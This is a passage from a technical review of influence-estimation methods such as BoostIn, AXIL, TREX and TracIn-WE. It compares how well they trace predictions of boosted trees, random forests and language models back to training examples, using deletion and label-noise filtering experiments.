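*Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) introduced two more estimators, both adapted from methods designed for neural networks.

BoostIn is a version of TracIn that treats each new tree as a training step. It estimates how much a training example changed the value of the query's leaf in that tree, multiplies this by the rate at which the query's loss was changing with its prediction, and adds up the results:

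$$I_{\text{BoostIn}}(z_i,q)=\eta\sum_{t:\,\ell_t(i)=\ell_t(q)}\frac{\partial L(q)}{\partial\hat y_t}\cdot\frac{g_i+h_iv_\ell}{\sum_{j\in\ell}h_j+\lambda}$$

The sum includes only trees in which the training example and the query share a leaf, $\ell$. The derivatives are those at tree $t$. A positive score means the example helped.

The fraction is the direct effect from LeafInfluence with the sign reversed. BoostIn therefore ignores the cascade, as SinglePoint does. The two differ only in how they treat the query. SinglePoint multiplies every tree's contribution by the slope of the query's loss at the end of training, which is close to zero if the model predicts the query well. BoostIn uses the slope at each tree, so early trees, which usually reduce the loss most, get more weight.

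BoostIn takes time of order $Tn$ per query. It needs only the derivatives from training and a record of which leaf each example reached.

TREX applies representer points to a kernel stand-in, which measures the similarity of two examples by the leaves that they share. The stand-in's prediction is

$$\hat f(q)=\sum_i\alpha_i\,k(x_i,q),$$

where $k$ is the similarity and $\alpha_i$ is a weight for each training example. Each term is one training example's contribution to the stand-in's prediction. Once the kernel model is ready, scoring the training set for a query takes time of order $n$.

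### The comparison on 22 datasets

Brophy and colleagues compared these estimators on 22 real datasets with four boosting libraries: LightGBM, XGBoost, CatBoost and scikit-learn. They used five tests. In one, they removed the highest-ranked examples and measured the change in a single query's loss. In another, called targeted label edits, they changed those examples' labels instead. The other three measured effects on many test examples at once, including whether an estimator could find wrong labels.

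BoostIn was best or tied for best in most of the tests, and it was about 10,000 times faster than LeafInfluence. Its main weakness was targeted label edits. BoostIn estimates the effect of reducing an example's weight, which can be quite different from the effect of changing its label. If an example's residual equals the average in its leaf, removing the example doesn't change the leaf value, but changing its label does.

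Sharchilev and colleagues reported that their LeafInfluence algorithms ran much faster than retraining, but Brophy and colleagues found that LeafInfluence took longer to set up than it took to retrain the model once for every training example. A single training run takes time roughly proportional to $n$, so $n$ runs take time proportional to $n^2$, as does LeafInfluence. Either can therefore be faster, depending on the quality of the code, and the popular boosting libraries are extremely well optimised.

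LeafInfluence is as specialised as BoostIn but slower, so specialisation alone does not make an estimator fast. BoostIn is fast because it leaves out the cascade, which takes more computation than anything else that the structure of boosting lets an estimator calculate.

The study is still the strongest evidence for the conjecture among methods that analyse the model in use. It covers regression and classification, checks the estimates by retraining, and includes LOO as a general alternative. But the original versions of influence functions and TracIn can't run on trees, so the study doesn't show how a specialised estimator compares with a fast general one. Two of BoostIn's three designers, Hammoudeh and Lowd, also wrote the survey that contains the conjecture.

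### Why leave-one-out does poorly on groups

LOO retraining consistently found the single most influential training example for a query, as expected, since it directly measures the effect of removing each example. But it was poor at finding the most influential set. Removing the examples with the highest LOO scores as a group changed the query's loss less than removing those BoostIn ranked highest, even though BoostIn only approximates the effect of a deletion.

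A likely reason is that removing one example can change the splits. Suppose a tree splits on age because the gain is 10.1, compared with 10.0 for income. Five training examples each contribute 0.3 to the gain from age and nothing to the gain from income. Removing any one of them makes the tree split on income, which changes the prediction for the query by 2, so each has a LOO effect of 2. Removing all five causes the same switch, so their joint effect is still about 2. Five other examples that each shift a leaf value by 1 would have a joint effect of about 5, but LOO ranks them lower.

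Conversely, LOO can miss examples' influence completely. If the gain from age were 10.5, removing any one of the five examples would not change the split, but removing any two would.

LOO can also miss the influence of duplicates here, even if the splits stay the same, because later trees can make up for a deletion. Suppose two identical training examples have a target of 6 and a third example has a target of 2. The starting prediction is 3 and the learning rate is 1. The first tree puts all three in one leaf, and the second separates the copies from the third example. For a query that falls in the same leaves as the copies, the two trees add 5/3 and 4/3, so the model predicts 6. If one copy is removed, the trees add 1 and 2 and the model still predicts 6, but if both are removed, it predicts 2.

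LOO and LeafRefit therefore give each copy a score of zero. LeafInfluence also gives zero, because the direct effect in the first tree and the cascade in the second cancel exactly. BoostIn leaves out the cascade, so the first tree's effect remains in both copies' scores. If the query's target is 6, both scores are positive, and a deletion test would remove the copies together.

This may explain an odd result in a later comparison. Geertsema and Lu (2023), in *AXIL*, ran deletion tests on regression datasets, 14 of which had results for both BoostIn and LeafInfluence. On all 14, removing the examples that BoostIn ranked highest caused a larger average change in predictions than removing those that LeafInfluence ranked highest, although some of the differences were tiny. LeafInfluence follows the effects of a small change in weight more faithfully, but it was no better at finding influential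 groups.

Whether ignoring structural change is an error therefore depends on the question. Predicting what would happen if one patient's record were deleted requires the actual effect, including any change in the splits, and LeafRefit's score of 0.10 shows how badly the fixed-structure assumption can fail there. But when the goal is to find a set of examples that together explain a prediction, ignoring structural change is a useful kind of smoothing, because it removes jumps that depend on whether one particular example tips the balance between two splits.

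The smoothing has a drawback, however. After flipping labels, Sharchilev and colleagues took the 50 test examples whose loss had risen most and, for each one, removed the training examples that appeared most harmful. SinglePoint was about as good as the more exact versions at reducing the loss on the targeted test example. But on two of the three datasets, it left the model worse on the rest of the test set than versions that followed the cascade through eight or more leaves. They describe this as overfitting to the targeted example. An approximation that takes little compute may therefore find the right training examples for one test example and still be a poor guide to cleaning a dataset.

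These experiments don't separate the effects of splits from those of the cascade. Comparing LOO with LeafRefit in the same deletion test would do so directly, since both include the cascade but only LOO includes changes in the splits. If LeafRefit found more influential groups than LOO, the jumps caused by those changes would explain the difference.

### Exact weights for regression

A 2026 revision of Geertsema and Lu's 2023 paper compares their method, AXIL, with BoostIn, TREX and LeafInfluence. AXIL calculates how much a prediction would change if one training target changed and the splits stayed the same. This calculation is exact for boosting with squared error.

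The reason is that every step after choosing the splits is linear in the targets. The starting prediction is an average of the targets, each leaf value is an average of residuals, and each new prediction is a sum. The final prediction must therefore be a weighted sum of the training targets:

$$\hat y_q=\sum_i k_{q,i}\,y_i$$

In the earlier example with A, B and C, working through the two trees gives

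$$\hat y_C=y_C+\tfrac14y_A-\tfrac14y_B=5+0.5-1.5=4.$$

AXIL includes the effect that a change in one tree has on later trees, so B has a negative weight in C's prediction even though the two never share a leaf. If B's target rose by 1, the first tree would raise the prediction for A by ½, and the second tree would then lower the leaf A shares with C by ¼.

If $K_t$ is the table of weights for all training predictions after $t$ trees, and $W_t$ is the operation that replaces each number with the average in its leaf, then

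$$K_t=K_{t-1}+\eta\,W_t(I-K_{t-1}).$$

Each tree assigns weights to the part of the targets that the previous trees have not explained. The full table of weights would take 8 terabytes for a million training examples. Geertsema and Lu avoid building it by starting from the query and going through the trees in reverse, with one round of averaging per tree. This gives the weights for one query in time of order $Tn$, the same order as BoostIn. With 100 trees and 10 million training examples, they explained 10 predictions in about two minutes.

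AXIL weights do not measure deletion effects, because removing a training example leaves fewer examples in the averages and so changes the other weights. In the example, B's term in the sum is −1.5, so dropping that term would raise the prediction for C by 1.5, but removing B from the training data raises it by 1.

The first comparison in the revised paper tests sensitivity to labels. Geertsema and Lu raised randomly chosen training targets by one standard deviation, kept the splits fixed and compared the resulting changes in predictions with each method's scores. AXIL had a correlation of 1 on all 20 datasets, which follows from its definition. The average correlation was about 0.67 for TREX and 0.28 for BoostIn. This is not strong evidence against BoostIn, because its scores describe the query's loss, so their sign, unlike that of an AXIL weight, depends on whether the prediction was too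 high or too low.

The second comparison is more informative, because AXIL's proof does not guarantee success in it. For up to 100 queries in each dataset, between 0.1 and 2 per cent of the training examples were removed, starting with those that had the largest absolute scores. A LightGBM model was then retrained from scratch, and the absolute changes in the prediction were averaged. LeafInfluence was too slow for the six largest datasets.

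| Method | Best, or not significantly worse than the best | Clear wins |
|---|---|---|
| AXIL | 18 of 20 | 5 |
| BoostIn | 11 of 20 | 2 |
| TREX | 9 of 20 | 0 |
| LeafInfluence | 1 of 14 | 0 |

AXIL caused a larger average change than BoostIn on 16 of the 20 datasets. Its advantage was greatest on the Titanic passenger data, where the average change was 14.0 for AXIL, 9.8 for TREX, 7.2 for BoostIn and 1.3 for random deletion. The advantage was much smaller on most datasets. On the concrete strength data, for example, the average change was 3.84 for AXIL, 3.27 for BoostIn and 0.85 for random deletion.

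Sensitivity to labels predicts the effect of deletions surprisingly well, and the formulas suggest why. In a leaf with $n_\ell$ examples, raising one target by 1 raises the leaf value by $1/n_\ell$. Removing the example changes the leaf value by approximately $(v_\ell-r_i)/n_\ell$, where $r_i$ is its residual. BoostIn and LeafInfluence include the extra factor $(v_\ell-r_i)$, so an example whose residual is close to the leaf value gets a score close to zero, which is a version of the low-loss penalty. AXIL gives such an example full weight, which is useful if the deletion test removes the whole group. In the example with two copies, AXIL gives each copy a weight of ½ and the third example a weight of zero.

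The design of the test may also have helped AXIL. When examples are ranked by absolute score, BoostIn's list can mix some that raise the query's prediction with others that lower it, and removing both together can leave the prediction almost unchanged. Brophy and colleagues ranked only by positive influence and measured the query's loss, which suits BoostIn better.

AXIL was clearly faster than the other methods. The table shows how many seconds each method took to explain 10 predictions from a trained model, including any preparation.

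| Dataset | Examples | AXIL | BoostIn | TREX | LeafInfluence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | 308 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 5.92 |
| Concrete | 1,030 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 32.9 |
| Red wine | 1,599 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 64.9 |
| CPU | 8,192 | 0.10 | 1.03 | 7.32 | too slow |
| Grid stability | 10,000 | 0.15 | 1.33 | 1.48 | too slow |

On these small datasets, LeafInfluence took about 20 to 220 times as long as BoostIn. This gap is far below four orders of magnitude, but it generally grew with dataset size.

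AXIL's main limitation is that it requires squared-error loss. A boosted classifier usually starts from the logarithm of the odds, $\log\frac{m}{n-m}$, where $m$ of the $n$ training labels are positive. With three training examples, this is −0.69 for one positive label and 0.69 for two. The starting value depends only on how many labels are positive, so a weighted sum of the labels would have to weight them equally. A weight of −0.69 gives the right value for one positive label but −1.39 for two, so no fixed set of weights can produce both values. Geertsema and Lu prove that the same problem arises for any larger training set containing both classes. Later trees could restore linearity only if they cancelled the error exactly.

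Absolute error and some penalties on leaf values also rule out exact weights. If each tree trains on a random sample of the rows, the formula still works, but it requires a record of which rows each tree used, which LightGBM does not provide.

### Random forests and later versions of BoostIn

A random forest averages trees that are trained independently, so a change to one tree does not affect the others. With the splits fixed, an example affects only the leaves that contain it. The forest's prediction is a weighted average of the training targets, where each example's weight is its share of the query's leaf, averaged across the trees. This holds for both regression and classification, since a leaf's predicted probability is its proportion of positive labels. If the trees use samples drawn with replacement, the weights must also reflect how often each tree drew each example.

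*Enhanced Local Explainability and Trust Scores with Random Forest Proximities* (2023) uses these weights to describe a forest as a nearest-neighbour model with a learned distance measure. Two examples are close if they often end up in the same leaf. This description matches the forest's predictions exactly, unlike the nearest-neighbour stand-ins for deep networks. However, it treats the splits as fixed, even though they also depend on the training examples.

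A forest's prediction may depend on a very large number of examples with tiny weights, which makes the exact explanation hard to read. *Example-Based Explanations of Random Forest Predictions* (2023) changes the model to predict using only the examples with the highest weights, so a short list of examples explains the prediction completely. Any approximation is then in the prediction rather than the explanation, and a user can measure its effect directly as a change in the model's accuracy.

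*Interpretable Network-assisted Random Forest+* estimates the effect of deleting a training example from a forest that also uses data about how the examples are connected, such as friendships in a social network. It treats the leaves as fixed features of a linear model, so a closed-form formula can give approximate leave-one-out parameters for each tree without refitting. The paper scores a training example by the average squared change in the test predictions, which measures how much the example matters but not whether it helps or harms.

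The same locality can reduce the computation needed for Shapley values. Yang (2026), in *Local Shapley*, restricts the calculation to the training examples that can affect a given query, such as those that share its leaves in a tree. Different queries often involve the same subsets of training examples, so the algorithm trains one model per subset and reuses it. The restriction doesn't change the Shapley values if the other examples have no effect on the query. This condition holds for a forest with fixed splits, but not for boosted trees in general. B shares no leaf with C, yet removing B changes the prediction for C. Yang reports much less retraining across several families of models, with scores close to those from the full calculation.

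*Enhancing Influence Estimation in Gradient Boosted Decision Trees Through Hierarchical Analysis* (Choubey, 2025) keeps BoostIn's approach but relaxes its rule that a training example counts only if it shares a leaf with the query. The rule is rather strict because a slightly different split can separate two very similar examples. The new version, BoostInLCA, did better than BoostIn in three of five experiments on 13 datasets and about as well in the other two. All five experiments used one boosting library, ABCBoost.

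The evidence of an improvement over BoostIn is strongest for AXIL, but only for regression with squared error, and mainly when the aim is to explain a prediction rather than a loss. BoostInLCA could be used more widely but has less evidence behind it. Neither method has been compared with BoostIn in tests as broad as those by Brophy and colleagues, who evaluated BoostIn on 22 datasets and four libraries. BoostIn remains the safer choice for boosted classifiers.

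## Deletion and filtering experiments on text classifiers

While BoostIn exploits the structure of a model, TracIn-WE (WE stands for word embeddings) was the first prominent estimator built for a type of data. Yeh, Taly and colleagues introduced it in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022) for models that classify text, for example by marking comments as toxic or harmless. They argue against using only a network's last layer, as representer points do, although Yeh had led the earlier work on that method.

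Researchers often restrict gradient methods to the last layer of a language model because calculating and comparing gradients for every parameter takes too much compute. Yeh and colleagues argue that the last layer gives poor scores and that the first layer, which turns tokens into vectors, gives much better ones. Vitel and Chhabra (2025) tested this on larger models in *First is Not Really Better Than Last* and disagreed. However, the experiments differ so much that some of the results don't conflict.

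### The cancellation effect

Training examples can push the same parameter in opposite directions. Suppose one example pushes a parameter up by 5 and another pushes it down by 4. The parameter rises by only 1, but if the query's gradient for that parameter is large, TracIn gives both examples large scores with opposite signs. Such scores mostly cancel when added together, but they can still dominate the ranking of individual examples. Yeh and colleagues call this the cancellation effect and measure it with a ratio:

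$$C(W)=\frac{\sum_t \eta_t\sum_i\lVert\nabla_W L(z_i;\theta_t)\rVert}{\sum_t\lVert W_{t+1}-W_t\rVert}$$

The numerator is the total push from the training examples on a set of parameters $W$, summed over the saved checkpoints $t$. The denominator is how far those parameters moved between checkpoints. In the example, the ratio is 9.

Yeh and colleagues measured the cancellation ratio in a small convolutional network that sorts AG News articles into four topics. Excluding embeddings, the network had 21,222 parameters, of which 102 were biases (constants added to a unit's input). The total push on the biases was slightly larger than on all the weights together, but the biases moved only about a sixth as far, so their cancellation ratio was 6.6 times as high.

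They then ran deletion tests, in which removing the examples with the highest influence scores should lower the model's score for the correct class, and removing those with the most negative scores should raise it. Leaving the bias parameters out of TracIn increased the average fall from 0.036 to 0.065 and the average rise from 0.011 to 0.046.

The table shows how TracIn did with different layers of the same network, without the biases.

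| Layers | Cancellation ratio | Change after removing helpful examples | Change after removing harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (embeddings) | 1,863 | −0.077 | 0.045 |
| Second | 2,019 | −0.075 | 0.022 |
| Third | 3,126 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| Last | 2,966 | −0.016 | −0.032 |
| All | 2,368 | −0.065 | 0.046 |

TracIn worked clearly better with the first layer than with the last. Removing the examples identified as harmful using the last layer even made the predictions worse. But TracIn did about as well with all the layers as with the first alone, so using the first layer was mostly an improvement over the shortcut of using only the last layer, rather than over the full method.

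The evidence that cancellation explains these differences is weaker. The ratio separates the two early layers from the two later ones, but the comparison covers only four layers of one small network. Yeh and colleagues also found that gradients from different texts become more alike in later layers. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients that point the same way, rose from 0.035 in the first layer to 0.23 in the last. They suggest that texts share more of the network's processing in later layers, which makes it harder to tell which texts matter to a query.

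The low-loss penalty may be another reason for the last layer's poor results. On average, in a dataset of toxic and harmless comments, 49 of the 100 training comments that last-layer TracIn ranked highest were also among the 100 with the largest loss gradients, while only 22 were among the 100 whose features were most similar to the query's. One training comment was among the 20 most helpful or 20 most harmful for 39 of the 40 queries.

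### How TracIn-WE scores texts and words

Because each token has its own vector in the embedding layer, TracIn-WE sums gradient products only over the tokens that two texts share:

$$I_{\text{WE}}(z_i,q)=\sum_t\eta_t\sum_{w\in z_i\cap q}\nabla_w L(z_i;\theta_t)\cdot\nabla_w L(q;\theta_t)$$

Here $\nabla_w$ is the gradient with respect to the vector for token $w$. The formula gives exactly the same result as ordinary TracIn on the whole embedding layer. Its running time depends on the number of shared tokens (typically fewer than five, according to Yeh and colleagues) and the length of each vector, but not on the size of the vocabulary. An influence function for the same layer would require inverting a Hessian with millions of rows.

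The table gives their running times on the AG News network, converted to the time needed to score 50,000 training examples for one query, excluding preparation.

| Method | Parameters in the layer | Time per query |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn, last layer | 440 | 0.4 seconds |
| TracIn-WE | 3.2 million | 20 seconds |
| Influence function, second layer | 6,400 | 83 minutes |

TracIn-WE is slower than last-layer TracIn, but it makes a very large layer usable. A second version keeps only the ten positions with the largest gradients in each text. This saves storage for long texts and stops frequent but unimportant words from dominating the score.

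Since the formula has one term for each shared token, it also shows which words in a training example matter to a query. One training comment, labelled non-toxic, calls its reader "too lazy" and contains the phrase "end it". Its score for a toxic comment that also calls someone lazy was −9.2, with −7.6 from "lazy". Its score for another toxic comment, which mentions the "lazy days of summer" and urges someone to end their life, was −3.45, with −3.12 from "end" and only −0.25 from "lazy".

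The same word can have different effects because its gradient passes back through the whole network, so it depends on the rest of the text. Yeh and colleagues illustrate this with sentence pairs from an entailment task, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. In one pair, a speaker finds a man annoying and does "not" like him. The gradient product for "not" between this pair and one in which the speaker finds reading boring and does not like to read was 0.34. Between the first pair and one containing "not only", which isn't a negation, it was −0.05.

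Texts with no words in common can still influence each other through the start and end tokens that many language models add to every input. The gradients of these tokens reflect the whole text. In versions of the sentence pairs reworded to share no words, the start and end tokens gave influence scores of 1.15 for the two about dislike and −0.05 for the unrelated one.

TracIn-WE scores can also group training examples that may have similar labelling errors. Yeh and colleagues divided the influence between each pair of examples by the square root of the product of their self-influences, then clustered AG News articles that the network often misclassified. Two of the clusters contained near-copies of the same sentence with inconsistent labels.

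### Deletion tests for single queries

The main experiments used BERT models. For the toxic comments and AG News, Yeh and colleagues fine-tuned a two-layer version of BERT on 50,000 examples. They removed 10 to 100 training examples for each of 40 comments and 100 news articles. For MNLI, an entailment dataset with 433,000 sentence pairs, they used BERT-Base, which has 110 million parameters. They removed 20 to 5,000 examples for each of 30 queries. They retrained the model ten times for each deletion.

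They also tested a control that replaced last-layer similarity with TF-IDF, a measure of word overlap that gives more weight to rare words. The first number in each cell of the table is the average change in the correct class's score after removing helpful examples, and the second is the average change after removing harmful ones. "Best last-layer result" is the best result among influence functions, representer points and TracIn, except on MNLI, where TracIn was the only last-layer method tested.

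| Dataset and model | Best last-layer result | TF-IDF control | TracIn-WE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, BERT | −0.013, 0.023 | −0.067, 0.063 | −0.100, 0.149 |
| AG News, BERT | −0.021, 0.033 | −0.090, 0.072 | −0.166, 0.130 |
| MNLI, BERT-Base | 0.006, 0.026 | −0.004, 0.005 | −0.198, 0.169 (ten-position version) |
| Toxicity, RoBERTa | −0.011, 0.023 | −0.001, 0.006 | −0.030, 0.033 |

Yeh and colleagues claim a 4- to 10-fold improvement, which matches the BERT results. On MNLI, removing 60 examples chosen by one version of TracIn-WE changed predictions more than removing 5,000 chosen by last-layer TracIn.

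With RoBERTa, which is larger and more thoroughly pretrained than BERT, TracIn-WE's effects were only 1.4 to 2.7 times as large as the best last-layer results. The standard deviations were about 0.02, so the difference could easily be due to chance. This is a serious gap in the evidence, because RoBERTa was the only test of whether the result holds beyond BERT.

The TF-IDF control suggests that simple word overlap explains part of TracIn-WE's success. On the toxic comments and AG News, it achieved 42 to 67 per cent of TracIn-WE's effect. On MNLI it achieved almost none, probably because a single negation can change the correct answer while leaving nearly all the words the same.

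In another experiment, the researchers tried to correct 40 misclassified comments about which the model was fairly uncertain. Retraining without removing anything corrected 30 per cent of them. Removing the 50 most harmful training comments corrected 33 per cent when they were ranked by a last-layer influence function and 73 per cent when they were ranked by TracIn-WE. Average accuracy fell by only 0.01 per cent. Blanking out one word in each of the 200 most harmful comments, as ranked by TracIn-WE, corrected 70 per cent.

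The start and end tokens were less useful in practice. For each toxicity query, Yeh and colleagues considered only the 5,000 training comments with the least word overlap. When they froze the embeddings during training, removing the comments selected by TracIn-WE changed the query's score by −0.018 and 0.026, about twice as much as removing those selected by the last-layer methods. Without the common tokens, the effect disappeared. When the embeddings were also trained, as in the main experiments, no method found comments whose removal had the expected effect.

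Their explanation is that words with similar embeddings stay similar when the embeddings are frozen, so what the model learns about one also applies to the other. If the embeddings can change, the words may become less similar. Comments without shared words may therefore have had little influence to find.

None of these tests used an influence function on all layers of BERT, so they don't show whether leaving out the Hessian does any harm. *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* (2021) gives some evidence that it does little harm. In deletion tests with 50 queries each from MNLI and a set of film reviews, influence functions and plain gradient products, which leave out the Hessian, chose many of the same training examples and had similar results.

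### Filtering wrong labels in larger models

Single-query deletion tests take a great deal of computation. The toxicity experiment involved about 48,000 fine-tuning runs, and the MNLI experiment took more than 100,000 hours on Google's TPUs. Vitel and Chhabra needed far fewer runs because they scored each training example by its influence on a whole validation set, removed the lowest-scoring examples and retrained once for each setting and random seed.

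The experiments used eight tasks from GLUE, a language-understanding benchmark that includes sentiment, paraphrase and entailment. Each task had up to 4,500 training examples, with 20 per cent of the labels flipped. The models were RoBERTa-Large (355 million parameters), Llama-3.2 1B, Qwen-2.5 1.5B and Mistral 7B, all fine-tuned with LoRA, which freezes the pretrained network and trains small matrices added to it.

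After fine-tuning on the noisy data, the researchers computed influence scores separately for the embeddings, four equal groups of attention layers and the classification head, which is the last layer. They used TracIn, a cosine version that ignores the length of the gradients, and DataInf, a fast approximation to influence functions for models fine-tuned with LoRA. They then removed the 30 per cent of training examples with the lowest scores, retrained, and recorded the best test accuracy, repeating each experiment with ten seeds. This removed 1,350 of the 4,500 training examples, but only 900 had wrong labels, so even a perfect filter would have removed 450 correctly labelled examples.

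The table shows TracIn's results with its scores averaged over the validation set. Each figure is the win rate for one part of the network, which is the share of comparisons with other parts in which filtering by that part gave higher accuracy.

| Part of the network | RoBERTa-Large | Llama-3.2 1B | Qwen-2.5 1.5B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, by TracIn-WE | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
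| Embeddings, whole layer | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| First quarter of attention layers | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Second quarter | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Third quarter | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Last quarter | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Classification head | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

The embeddings beat the classification head in all four models, as Yeh and colleagues would predict. But in Llama, Qwen and Mistral, at least one group of attention layers did better than TracIn-WE. The two embedding rows should be identical in theory, but they differ by as much as 0.11, so smaller differences elsewhere in the table may not be meaningful.

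DataInf and the cosine version also worked best with the first half of the attention layers in Llama and Mistral. In Qwen, the third quarter worked as well as the second, and in RoBERTa the later attention layers were best. On most Mistral tasks, accuracy with the best part of the network was 10 to 15 per cent higher than with the worst, which was usually the classification head.

On Llama, no layer group clearly beat removing 30 per cent of the data at random. Many wrongly labelled examples received some of the highest scores, so filtering kept them. In a follow-up test, Vitel and Chhabra computed scores from single LoRA matrices in the eighth and ninth attention layers. With the cosine version and a different way of combining scores, both matrices beat random removal, with p-values below 0.01. Vitel and Chhabra had chosen these matrices for being especially good at finding the wrong labels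 in the same datasets, so the test rather favoured them.

### Whether cancellation predicts success

Vitel and Chhabra also calculated a cancellation ratio at a single checkpoint, where 1 means all the gradients point the same way. The embeddings had the lowest ratio in each of the three models they report: 2.2 in RoBERTa, 2.9 in Llama and 3.5 in Mistral. The ratio hardly predicted how well a set of scores worked. Its rank correlation with accuracy after filtering was between −0.4 and 0.3 for every method and way of combining scores. For example, Llama's classification head had a ratio of 3.1, lower than that of any group of attention layers, but it was the worst part of the network for filtering.

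They also prove that including a parameter with a high cancellation ratio can widen the gap between the scores of a wrongly labelled example and a correct one. Suppose the gradients for one parameter are −1 for the wrongly labelled example and 2 for the correct one, and those for a second parameter are −5 and 5, which cancel completely. For a validation example with a gradient of 1 on both parameters, using only the first parameter gives scores of −1 and 2, a gap of 3, while using both gives −6 and 7, a gap of 13.

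Cancellation is useful here because the two examples should have opposite effects. But if the validation example's gradient on the second parameter is −1, the scores become 4 and −3, and the wrong label looks helpful. The theorem concerns only the size of the gap, so it shows that cancellation can help but doesn't establish that it usually does.

The noise detection rate, the share of the wrong labels that fall in the 30 per cent of examples a method removes, was a better guide. With averaged scores, its correlation with accuracy after filtering was between 0.4 and 0.7. Measuring it requires no retraining on filtered data but does require knowing which labels are wrong, so it is mainly useful in experiments with planted errors. The second of the two matrices that LoRA adds to each layer's value projection was usually the best for finding wrong labels. The value projection determines what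 information tokens pass to one another.

### Averaging, ranking and voting

An average over the validation set can depend heavily on a few scores that are very large in magnitude. Suppose training example A is wrongly labelled and has scores of −1, −1 and −1 on three validation examples, while example B is correctly labelled and has scores of −10, 2 and 2. B has the lower average (−2 versus −1), so a filter would remove it first, even though it helps with two of the three validation examples.

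Vitel and Chhabra tried two alternatives. In ranking, each validation example and layer ranks the training examples, and the method adds up the ranks instead of the scores. In voting, each validation example and layer casts votes for removal. The lowest-scoring training example gets $k$ votes, the next gets $k-1$, and so on down to zero:

$$V(z_i)=\sum_{v,l}\max\big(k-r_{v,l}(i),\,0\big)$$

Here $r_{v,l}(i)$ is the number of training examples that score lower than $z_i$ for validation example $v$ in layer $l$. With $k=1$, A gets two votes and B gets one, so the filter removes A first. On Qwen, values of $k$ between 10 and 50 usually worked best for TracIn and DataInf.

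The effect on Mistral was large. This table shows TracIn's win rate against all the other settings tested on the model, and its accuracy on SST-2, a set of film reviews.

| Part of Mistral | Win rate, averaging | Win rate, voting | SST-2 accuracy, averaging | SST-2 accuracy, voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 0.50 | 0.76 | 80.4% | 87.4% |
| Layers 0–7 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 82.0% | 89.2% |
| Layers 8–15 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 75.7% | 90.1% |
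| Layers 16–23 | 0.34 | 0.73 | 70.2% | 90.5% |
| Layers 24–31 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 70.1% | 90.6% |
| Classification head | 0.27 | 0.75 | 74.1% | 90.3% |
| All | 0.27 | 0.81 | 73.9% | 90.7% |

Random removal had a win rate of 0.43 and an accuracy of 80.8 per cent on SST-2. Removing all the wrongly labelled examples, plus enough correctly labelled ones to bring the total removed to 30 per cent, gave an accuracy of 93.8 per cent.

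Voting raised the classification head from 12th to joint first in the overall ranking of settings. Since the head is only one part of the network, most of this gain must come from combining validation examples differently, not from combining layers. Voting also nearly removed the differences between layers, and on SST-2 the embeddings became the worst choice. Averaging was therefore largely responsible for the later layers' poor results. Their scores contained useful information about which labels were wrong, but a few large values probably hid it.

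Ranking and voting ignore validation examples that the model misclassified, while averaging includes them, so some of the improvement may come from this difference. Voting generally made the cosine version worse on Mistral; for layers 8–15, for example, accuracy on SST-2 fell from 88.9 to 76.4 per cent. The cosine version already removes differences in gradient length, so it needs less protection from very large scores.

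Voting did not help on every task. On CoLA, a task of judging whether sentences are grammatical, the classification head's accuracy was 75.4 per cent with voting, below the 77.9 per cent from random removal. On Llama, voting raised the head's win rate only from 0.17 to 0.28.

These results may help explain some earlier failures. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) tested on Llama 2 and Mistral 7B whether influence methods could find harmful data, the right class of training example and planted triggers. Vitel and Chhabra note that its poor results came from scores averaged over all layers, and argue that other choices of layer and aggregation could do better. On their own Mistral tasks, removing examples by TracIn scores averaged over all layers did worse than random removal, but they did not repeat the earlier paper's experiments.

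### What the two studies disagree about

The clearest conflict is over cancellation. Yeh and colleagues present it as the reason to avoid later layers, but Vitel and Chhabra found almost no relation between the cancellation ratio and filtering performance. Their study was not an exact replication, because they measured the ratio at one checkpoint and with frozen embeddings. Still, it covered three large models and eight tasks, while the original evidence comes from one small network, so the ratio is not a reliable way to choose layers.

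The papers disagree less about whether the first layer is better than the last, since it was better in both with averaged TracIn scores. Vitel and Chhabra object that attention layers are often better still. Yeh and colleagues have no evidence against this, because their BERT and RoBERTa experiments compared only the embeddings and the last layer.

Vitel and Chhabra did not test whether TracIn-WE can find the training examples behind a single prediction, a task that may suit the embeddings better than filtering does. A shared word such as "lazy" can link one training comment closely to one query, but over 500 validation examples, such links matter less than whether a label is wrong. Vitel and Chhabra also tested a different task, ranking training instructions from the same category as a query above those from other categories. Layers 20 to 24 generally did best on this task, while earlier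 layers did best in most of the filtering tests on the same models.

Model size could also explain some of the differences, especially given TracIn-WE's weak results on RoBERTa. However, in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) found that the task affects agreement between methods more than model size does. Across 12 methods, seven fine-tuned language models and five tasks, agreement between methods based on different information, such as gradients and word overlap, was low and varied with the task, but was consistent across model families and sizes. They did not test which methods were accurate.

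The most important missing comparison for the conjecture is between TracIn-WE and general TracIn on the middle or all layers of a large model, using single-query deletion. TracIn-WE's large advantage on BERT is over methods that used only the last layer. In the small AG News network, general TracIn on all layers was about as accurate as TracIn-WE, and in the filtering tests, scores from attention layers were often better. The structure of text clearly makes the embedding layer faster to use and word-level explanations possible, but there is much less evidence that it makes the scores more accurate.

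## Source-tracing tests and case studies on large language models

Yeh and colleagues could check TracIn-WE by retraining because BERT is small. Pretraining a model with billions of parameters takes far too much compute to repeat for every deletion, so researchers have had to judge influence estimates for such models in other ways. Some compare the estimates with the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), the local target that Bae and colleagues defined. Others test whether an estimator finds the text that states a fact, or whether one more training step on the text it finds changes the model's answer. Researchers can still repeat fine-tuning, which takes much less compute.

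### How EK-FAC approximates a layer's curvature

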